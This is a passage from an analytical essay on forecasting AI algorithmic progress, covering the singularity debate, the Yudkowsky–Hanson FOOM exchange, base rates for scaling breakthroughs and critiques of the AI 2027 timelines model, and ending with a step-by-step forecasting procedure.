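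Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at their usual pace grew 18-fold. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first, and argues that the remaining fish are harder to catch whether people or AI systems do the fishing.

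Progress needn't slow as ideas get harder to find if research effort grows fast enough, and Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of the singularity build diminishing returns into their models. His argument may be stronger against a scaling breakthrough than against steady gains in efficiency. A large supply of small improvements can sustain progress even as each takes more work, but if only a handful of architectures have better scaling exponents, there may be few left to find.

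He also uses scaling laws as evidence. In a note, he observes that they relate loss to compute by a power law, which falls short even of the proportional returns that Chalmers needs. This is a good objection to anyone who expects explosive growth from more compute alone, but it is weaker against those who forecast a better method, because they expect the present law to stop describing the best systems.

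Thorstad's criticism of another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, applies more directly to scaling. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a single clever software insight might be enough to produce superintelligence. Thorstad grants that this could happen, but replies that Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely, so the suggestion only restates the hope. The same reply works against anyone who predicts that AI will find a new architecture on the grounds that nobody has ruled one out. It works less well against Altman, who cites a precedent, though a weak one, by making a comparison with the LSTM.

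Thorstad's critics mostly defend weaker claims. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak version has much better support and would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar position, rejecting the most extreme scenarios while treating rapid self-improvement as credible, and neither position requires a better scaling exponent.

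An exchange about Davidson's paper shows that a good argument for faster research can be a weaker argument for discovery. A commenter objected that copies of an AI researcher share the same training and blind spots, so running two isn't like hiring two people. Davidson's co-author replied that copies of a talented researcher could work on different tasks and learn new skills, whereas a company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates. That is a fair answer if the goal is to get more engineering done. But a new architecture may depend on trying an idea that most researchers would dismiss, and every copy might dismiss it. Liu's group gave its 16 agents different scientific backgrounds, which may partly solve the problem.

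### Can a causal argument override the record?

In November 2008, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, debated the economist Robin Hanson about how to forecast an event unlike any before it. Hanson wanted to start with a reference class, meaning past events similar enough to suggest what will happen next, while Yudkowsky wanted to start by reasoning about causes.

Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems by how well people understand them. If forecasters understand every part precisely, as with a moon rocket, they can calculate the outcome. If a problem closely resembles many earlier ones, they should expect a similar result and distrust their reasons for thinking this time is different. If the underlying causes are changing, he argued, past results are a poor guide, and forecasters do best to reason about the causes and accept only rough conclusions that have very lopsided support.

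Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed. He argued that if machines that think a million times faster took over the engineering, progress should speed up, however long the old rate had held. He was willing to predict "Things should speed up here", but not that the doubling time would halve.

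Hanson's reference class contained four sudden accelerations in growth: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thought another might be overdue, after which output would double every week to every month. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the probability of a break at a quarter to a half. In *Setting the Stage*, a post from the same debate, Hanson put the chance of one hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it at over 10 percent.

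Hanson denied that he was merely drawing analogies. He replied that everyone who thinks about a new event has to ignore some details and keep others, and that he preferred concepts economists had tested on many kinds of growth for decades. Yudkowsky answered that choosing what to group together already depends on a view of causes. He thought that putting farming and self-improving AI in one category almost assumes the conclusion. He later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can always offer another comparison.

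Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, describes the past jumps as a "useful if weak" starting point and denies that he believes in one true analogy. He argues that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has jumped only three times. He therefore thinks a new factor, such as machines that redesign themselves, is unlikely to cause a jump unless there is a specific reason to think it is unusually powerful. Richard Ngo makes a related criticism in *3rd discussion*, a record of his later exchanges with Yudkowsky. He argues that Yudkowsky relied on one powerful abstraction without allowing for how messy it becomes in the real world.

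Yudkowsky's rule for when reasoning about causes should override the past record is reasonable, and it gives forecasters a reason to expect faster progress than the old trend, but not a steeper scaling law. If AI systems replace human researchers, the cause of algorithmic progress changes, and there is a strong argument that at least some research will go faster. There is no comparably strong argument that the exponent will improve. A forecaster who sides with Hanson would note that very few of the many measured improvements to language models changed the exponent.

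The debaters' record doesn't settle which method is better. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the predictions they made along the way and concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better", though the result ranges from a tie to a clear win for him, depending on which topics count most. Hanson's support for Cyc, which it also records, was a notable miss. Cyc was a project to give computers common sense by writing out knowledge by hand. Hanson thought it reasonable to believe that architecture was overrated and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Language models did need a great deal of knowledge, but they got it by training on text, and their architecture turned out to matter.

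### What silence shows

All these arguments concern discoveries that haven't happened, but a company might already have made the discovery and kept it secret. The more likely the company would have been to announce it, the more the lack of an announcement counts against this possibility.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance, an invented starting estimate, that an AI system has already found a method that scales better. In 1,000 worlds that fit this estimate, an AI system has found such a method in 300. If a find would be public with probability 20 percent, the public would know about it in 60 of those worlds but not in the other 240. Adding the 700 worlds with no find gives 940 worlds where the public has heard of none, and 240 of them, or about 26 percent, contain one. If a find would be public with probability 90 percent, only 30 of 730 such worlds contain one, or about 4 percent.

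| Chance that a find would be public | Estimate after silence, starting from 30% | Estimate after silence, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 4% | 0.5% |

(The calculation assumes that nobody announces a find that doesn't exist.)

Companies differ in how much they publish, and each company's habits change. Google published the transformer's design and DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, so rivals could use both. With o1, OpenAI sold the model and showed how its performance grew with compute, but kept much of the training method secret. Amodei has mentioned compute multipliers of up to 10 without saying what they were. The last two cases suggest that the public may learn that a gain exists long before learning how it works.

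A better exponent would be hard to hide completely for long. Employees move between companies, as Shazeer did, and a model that performs much better than its compute seems to allow would attract attention. However, outsiders couldn't easily tell a better exponent from better data or a large constant-factor gain, and would have even more trouble telling whether a person or an AI system had the idea. A company would have commercial reasons both to advertise an AI system's discovery and to keep it secret. Something near the middle row therefore seems more reasonable than either extreme, though this is a guess.

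Whether a discovery would be public by now also depends on when it was made. If an unpublished discovery had an even chance of becoming public each year, one made three years ago would have about an 88 percent chance of being public by now, while one made a month ago would have only about a 6 percent chance. Agents capable of serious research are recent, so most of the discoveries they could have made would be recent too.

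If a company might keep a discovery secret, its silence is weaker evidence that it hasn't made one, but it still isn't evidence that it has. Even if the company would never reveal a discovery, hearing nothing leaves the estimate at 30 percent. A sudden change in what people publish can be evidence, however. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly suspected that they were working on a bomb. AI companies already withhold the details of much ordinary work, so similar gaps in their publications are much weaker evidence.

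### Who gains from the forecast

Laboratories and their investors benefit if people expect a breakthrough. That expectation helps them raise money and hire researchers, and it makes their current spending look sensible. GV had invested in Recursive Superintelligence, and Altman runs a company that would profit from a new architecture.

Critics also have positions to defend. Marcus says his newsletter has argued from the start that scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, which gave him a reason to read Altman's remark as a concession. But he is right that Altman didn't claim to have found the new architecture, and that fourteen months earlier Altman had sounded much more confident about knowing how to build AGI. Academics and forecasters on both sides also have reputations tied to their earlier claims.

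An incentive to make a forecast weakens it as evidence, without making it false, because the person might have made it anyway. Suppose a company has a 90 percent chance of predicting a breakthrough if its research is going well and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. An outsider who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the research was going well should raise that estimate to only about 11 percent after hearing the prediction. The same reasoning applies to a critic who would announce the end of scaling whatever the results. A statement deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interest or gives outsiders something to check, such as a scaling curve measured at several model sizes.

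### What a forecaster should specify

A forecast of an AI-found scaling breakthrough deserves to be called evidence-based if it includes:

- a defined quantity, such as the scaling exponent measured on the same text, with the same tokens and the same irreducible loss
- a date by which the discovery should have happened
- a probability
- a mechanism by which AI systems would find the method, with some evidence for each main step
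- an observation, chosen in advance, that would lower the probability

A hypothetical forecaster might give a 10 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, an independent group will confirm that a method first proposed by an AI system has a scaling exponent at least 10 percent higher than a well-tuned transformer's, measured over at least a thousandfold range of compute. Over a thousandfold range, the method's compute saving would grow by a factor of about 1.9, enough to detect in careful experiments. The forecaster might expect AI agents to find the method by ranking thousands of designs by how quickly they improve in small tests, with companies then paying to test the best ones at large scale. The forecaster could promise to halve the estimate if ten large tests had taken place by the end of 2028 and the advantage had shrunk in all of them.

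Anyone could fill in the five items with made-up numbers, so the evidence for the mechanism matters most. In this example, Gundlach's group has shown that a difference in exponents can be detected with small models, which supports the ranking step. The weakest step is the assumption that agents would propose a design worth finding, because most of their published successes so far are small gains or were tested over too narrow a range.

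Clark's forecast meets more of these requirements than most because it has a date and a probability. He also based it on public information, according to a passage quoted in akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, so outsiders can examine his reasons. But he defines the event as a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, and people could disagree for years about whether a system had qualified. Altman's undated bet on a new architecture is even harder to test, because a failed search in any given year wouldn't show that he was wrong.

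## How should forecasters weigh a breakthrough against the trend?

Forecasters should start from the measured trend and go above it only if they expect breakthroughs to be bigger or more frequent than before. Under plausible assumptions, allowing for extra breakthroughs barely changes the middle of a three-year forecast but makes very fast progress noticeably more likely. The size of that increase is hard to estimate because the history of AI contains only one or two scaling breakthroughs.

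### What the trend already includes

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. The transformer arrived during that period, so the rate already includes its contribution. A forecaster who extends the rate and then adds another discovery like the transformer counts breakthroughs twice.

Counting breakthroughs twice can produce a large error. Based on figures from Gundlach's group, the transformer and the corrected split between model size and data together contributed a gain of about 1,300-fold. Without them, the total gain falls from 22,000-fold to about 17-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Over three years, the full rate gives 15-fold progress and the reduced rate only about twofold. A forecaster can either use the full rate and assume that breakthroughs will keep coming as before, or use the reduced rate and add breakthroughs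 separately.

The rate of progress without breakthroughs is uncertain. If the transformer contributed 35-fold instead of 352-fold, that rate is 1.6-fold a year, close to what Patel and Han measured from 2019 onwards. But Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, over a period that began after the transformer was introduced. If the figure is right, and none of it comes from faster chips, ordinary improvements can sustain the old rate without another breakthrough like the transformer.

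Progress could also fall below the trend. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, says he expects this unless AI soon automates much of the research. Developers can't keep increasing their spending on chips at the present pace for many more years, and he doubts that Anthropic can keep roughly tripling its research staff each year into the 2030s. If growth in spending and staff slows, a breakthrough might only keep progress on the existing trend.

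### A base rate from a short history

A simple way to estimate the chance of a breakthrough is to count past ones. If they arrive at random, at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 - e^(-rt)

Gundlach's group found two changes between 2012 and 2023 whose gains grew with compute, the transformer and the corrected split of compute between model size and data. That rate implies a 42 percent chance of at least one such change in the next three years. But the corrected split doesn't count as a scaling breakthrough, and reasoning models, which do, came after 2023. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which changes are counted and over which years.

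| Changes counted | Period | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer and corrected split | 2012 to 2023 | 42% |
| Transformer only | 2012 to 2023 | 24% |
| Transformer and reasoning models | 2012 to 2026 | 35% |
| Transformer only | 2012 to 2026 | 19% |

Someone forecasting a better exponent should use the last row, because reasoning models didn't change the exponent of L(C).

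One event in 14 years is a tiny sample, so a standard 90 percent interval for the three-year chance runs from about 1 to 64 percent. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Far more people work on AI than in 2012, which should raise the rate, but researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries, which would lower it. People made all the past discoveries, so these percentages don't estimate the chance that an AI system will make the next one.

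These percentages also describe how often breakthroughs came while researchers were measuring the trend, so the trend already includes the effects of those breakthroughs. A forecast above the trend needs breakthroughs to come more often than they did then. Suppose the normal rate is one breakthrough in 11 years and automated research raises it by 40 percent. The chance that this increase produces an extra breakthrough within three years is about 10 percent.

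The history of other technologies suggests that very large jumps are much rarer. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports that the research project AI Impacts searched nearly forty technological trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress, at the previous rate, on some measure. They include the first nuclear weapon, which greatly increased the power of explosives for their weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which sped up messages between Europe and America. On average, a trend had about one such jump in a thousand years, which would make the chance of one in any three years about 0.3 percent.

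That isn't a fair base rate for a scaling breakthrough, though. Many of the trends covered centuries of slow change, and a century of progress is a very high threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, even the disputed 352-fold gain from the transformer is worth only about five years of progress. AI Impacts also looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so even 0.3 percent may be too high for an ordinary trend. The study is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a sudden leap equal to many decades of progress, but it provides little evidence about discoveries the size of the transformer.

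### The middle, the average and the tail

Suppose algorithmic efficiency continues to triple each year, for a 27-fold gain in three years, and there is a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough that multiplies that gain by 20, to 540-fold. The median forecast stays near 27-fold because the breakthrough is unlikely, but the mean rises to 0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × 540, or about 78-fold.

The middle figure alone doesn't show the effect of a possible breakthrough, and the mean is a number that neither case would produce. The mean also depends mostly on the multiplier, which is the input with the least evidence. The last column in this table uses the earlier calibration from Cunningham and colleagues, in which the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

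| Chance of an extra breakthrough | Multiplier | Middle forecast | Mean forecast | Average rise in the index from better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27 | 27 | 21 points |
| 5% | 20 | 27 | 53 | 22 points |
| 10% | 20 | 27 | 78 | 23 points |
| 20% | 20 | 27 | 130 | 25 points |
| 10% | 3.4 | 27 | 33 | 22 points |
| 10% | 100 | 27 | 294 | 24 points |

The mean gain in efficiency varies about elevenfold across the table, but the average rise in the index varies by only 4 points. The index follows the logarithm of efficiency, so a rare, huge gain has little effect on the index's average rise. Two forecasters could therefore predict nearly the same benchmark scores for next year but very different mean gains in efficiency.

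A multiplier of 20 within three years is also a generous assumption for a method whose advantage is a better exponent. Suppose developers adopt the hypothetical method, with an exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.093, where the two curves cross. If their compute then grows 4.1-fold a year, the old method would need about 3.4 times as much compute to match the new one after three years, and the multiplier would take about seven years to reach 20. To reach 20 in three years, the new method would have to be well ahead of the old one when it was discovered, or bring a different kind of gain.

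The right figure to use depends on the decision. The middle forecast suits someone who wants to know which products will probably be possible in 2029. The mean suits decisions whose payoff is proportional to efficiency, which are unusual. An organisation that would be in trouble if efficiency rose more than 100-fold needs to know how likely that is. The chance is close to zero on the trend alone and 10 percent with the breakthrough.

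Governments are often in that position. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls increasingly automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise". The experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely such a surprise was. A government can buy cheap protection without settling that disagreement, but it needs a rough probability before it spends heavily.

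### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters who extended the trend have sometimes underestimated progress. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the leading score on its index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. A forecaster who extended the old rate from that month would have predicted only about half of the rise. Reasoning models probably explain part of the difference, so an allowance for breakthroughs would have helped in this case.

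Which past rate a forecaster extends can matter as much as a breakthrough. Ho and colleagues extended the average rate of 0.55 capability units a year to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. If they had used the faster rate they measured after April 2024, 0.69 units a year, the same conversion would give a horizon nearly five times as long without assuming any new discovery.

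Experts sometimes expect slower progress than the trend implies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when a model would complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, with 80 percent success. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2028, and the public gave 2037. Ho and colleagues estimate that time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, double about every five months. Even if the time horizon were one hour in 2026, it would reach eight hours in 15 months at that pace.

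In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the two groups mostly forecast similar progress, and where they disagreed, experts tended to predict more. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster who works at METR writes that the software engineering predictions they made for 2026 on 14 January were already "much too conservative" a month later.

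The better lesson from these examples is to take the existing trend more seriously, not to expect more breakthroughs, because the experts' date for eight-hour tasks was later than the trend implied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which about half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research and the rest concerned real-world effects, such as cyberattacks and revenue. None were about new scaling methods, so a good record on them is some reason to trust a forecaster but doesn't test their judgement about scaling exponents.

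Forecasts of dramatic change have usually been too early. The dates Good and Yudkowsky gave have both passed. *AI 2027* sets its algorithmic breakthroughs in March 2027, so they aren't due yet, but its forecasters have already moved their dates later. When Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues started writing, 2027 was roughly his median for AGI. Lifland told AXRP that the median had moved later by the time they published.

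Some experts have underestimated how quickly measured performance would improve, while believers in an intelligence explosion have predicted a change in the nature of progress too early. These errors don't cancel out, and both are consistent with a strong trend and rare breakthroughs.

### What a threefold acceleration would take

A small survey comes closer to a forecast of a break in the trend. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute helped survey eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

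These figures are not estimates of the chance of a scaling breakthrough, because the question requires much more than that. If training compute normally grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, or about 3.5 million-fold in six years. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much. If it stayed at its normal rate, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 450-fold a year to fit six years of growth into two. The 20-fold breakthrough in the earlier example would raise two years' growth in effective compute from about 150-fold to about 3,000-fold, far short of the 3.5 million-fold required.

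(This is only a rough guide to what the participants had in mind. Their definition of effective compute relied on an imaginary panel that would judge the economic value of each model, and it included improvements made after pre-training, which they thought were the most likely to accelerate.)

The conditional forecasts are more useful than the headline figures. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median forecast would rise from 8 to 18 percent, close to the experts' 20.5 percent. Scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have changed neither group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected them by 2027. Measuring AI performance on longer, less well-defined research could therefore settle most of the disagreement about acceleration, while another saturated benchmark probably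 couldn't.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences of acceleration than about its probability. The survey asked about extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling within a year. For each event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5 percent and the experts' was above 18 percent. Someone preparing for disasters therefore needs to consider what would happen after acceleration as well as how likely it is. METR treats all the results as suggestive because the survey had only 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

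### A test case: the *AI 2027* timelines model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published a quantitative model alongside *AI 2027*, so readers can check in detail how a forecast above the trend works. The model, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

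The simpler of its two methods extends METR's time horizons, using the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. It starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In the exponential version, the doubling time stays the same, apart from a separate allowance for AI systems speeding up research. In the version that grows faster than exponentially, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

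4.5 × (1 - 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so on this curve the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The forecasters gave it 40 to 45 percent of the weight.

The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects that the model reaches an infinite horizon on the same date whatever the starting horizon. Even a system that could manage only a nanosecond of work would get there within 45 months, given the same initial doubling time. The date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, which the original model treated as certain. If the reduction were 1 percent, infinity would be more than 37 years away.

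Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues answer the point about the starting horizon well in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They argue that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker system should start with a much longer doubling time. Under their rule, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years to complete its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This removes the absurd result, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should be 10 percent quicker than the last.

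They give two arguments for some acceleration. First, an AI system that is better than people at every coding task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. Second, they argue that very long tasks mostly require the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so moving from a 100-year task to a 500-year task should require less new learning than moving from one minute to five.

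titotal replies that the curve takes AI from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, too little time for much more data or computing power to become available. And even if the horizon does eventually become infinite, it could grow exponentially for a long time first. In the interview, Lifland says that it is "very hard to set the shape" of the curve, and that his belief in eventual acceleration isn't very sensitive to past data. He nevertheless raised the weight on faster-than-exponential growth from 45 to about 90 percent. The conceptual case may be right, but the measurements collected so far can do little to confirm or refute it.

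To show how little the data constrain the answer, titotal drew six defensible fits to METR's results. Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it would need one of ten years.

| Assumption about the curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
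| Jurkovic's faster-than-exponential curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal doesn't endorse any of these curves or consider them equally likely. Lifland and colleagues agree that one can draw many different lines through the data. The spread from 2026 to never comes from the choice of curve and threshold, so collecting more simulation runs from one curve wouldn't reduce it.

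According to titotal, the model also double-counts some acceleration. Its more complex method starts at the future date when AI systems reach the top of RE-Bench, and assumes a doubling time of about three months from then on. The forecasters chose this short doubling time partly because growth might speed up before that date, but they also used it in the exponential version, which by definition has no such speed-up. The simulations also used dates based on the forecasters' own judgement rather than the curve they had fitted to the RE-Bench scores. Lifland and Kokotajlo defend adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, which is reasonable, but they accept that they should have made the adjustment clearer.

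titotal found another problem by running the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic believed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. The cause was a bug in the code, which had AI multiplying the speed of research by 3.06 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median on the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

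Later revisions went in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the April 2025 version had, more because the modelling changed than because of new evidence. Then, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His test is whether a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. A later update from the project brought the dates slightly closer again.

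Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes. But when rebuilding a model moves its median by several years, the original uncertainty should have been at least that wide. Lifland's 80 percent interval in April 2025 was wide, running from 2025 to 2039, but readers who remembered only the year in the title missed this. The model also wasn't independent support for the scenario's date, because the team worked out the timelines forecast late in the project, mainly to explain its reasoning.

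titotal concludes that people shouldn't base important decisions on a model with so little conceptual or empirical support. Lifland and colleagues reply that "the alternative to modeling is vibes" and give the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The degree costs a lot at first and pays off over decades, so the student has to assume something about AI, even if only that it won't matter. Commentators have also split the difference. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the technical critique but finds titotal too confident about what follows from it, and *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thinks that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

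Lifland and colleagues are right that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the decision. titotal's criticism matters most for how much weight to give the number. A student might reasonably prefer a shorter or cheaper degree because of a 10 or 30 percent chance of rapid change, without expecting it in 2027.

This model does not require a scaling breakthrough. Lifland and colleagues expect the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, even though they expect time horizons to accelerate. The acceleration comes from measuring AI against the time people take, and from AI systems doing more of the research.

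### A procedure

Someone who wants to forecast algorithmic progress over the next three years, with an allowance for a breakthrough, could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the measure and the period behind the trend.** List the breakthroughs that happened during the period. If the rate includes the transformer, another discovery of that size at the usual frequency adds nothing to the forecast.

2. **Extend more than one plausible rate.** At 1.6-fold a year, efficiency improves about fourfold in three years. If it triples each year, it improves 27-fold. Keep both figures, because the gap between them is uncertainty about ordinary progress.

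3. **Estimate the chance of an extra breakthrough.** Begin with a base rate, such as 24 percent in three years, and ask how much automated research would raise it. A 40 percent increase in the rate adds a chance of about 10 percent. If the forecast is about discoveries by AI systems, estimate their share separately.

4. **Estimate how much the breakthrough would bring by the forecast date.** A better exponent may bring only a threefold or fourfold gain in the first three years, even if it becomes far more valuable later. Use a larger multiplier, such as 20, only with a reason to expect the new method to start well ahead.

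5. **Report the figure that the decision needs.** For most planning, this is the middle forecast and a range around it. For safety measures, it is the chance of passing a stated threshold. If someone needs the mean, show how it changes with the multiplier.

6. **Run the method on the past.** Use only data from before April 2024 and see what it would have predicted for the two years that followed. A method that allows for no breakthroughs would probably have been too slow, and one that expects a large one every year would have been too fast.

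7. **Keep a record of each revision and its cause.** Separate changes that come from new measurements from changes that come from rebuilding the model. If rebuilding the model keeps moving the date by years, widen the range by at least as much.
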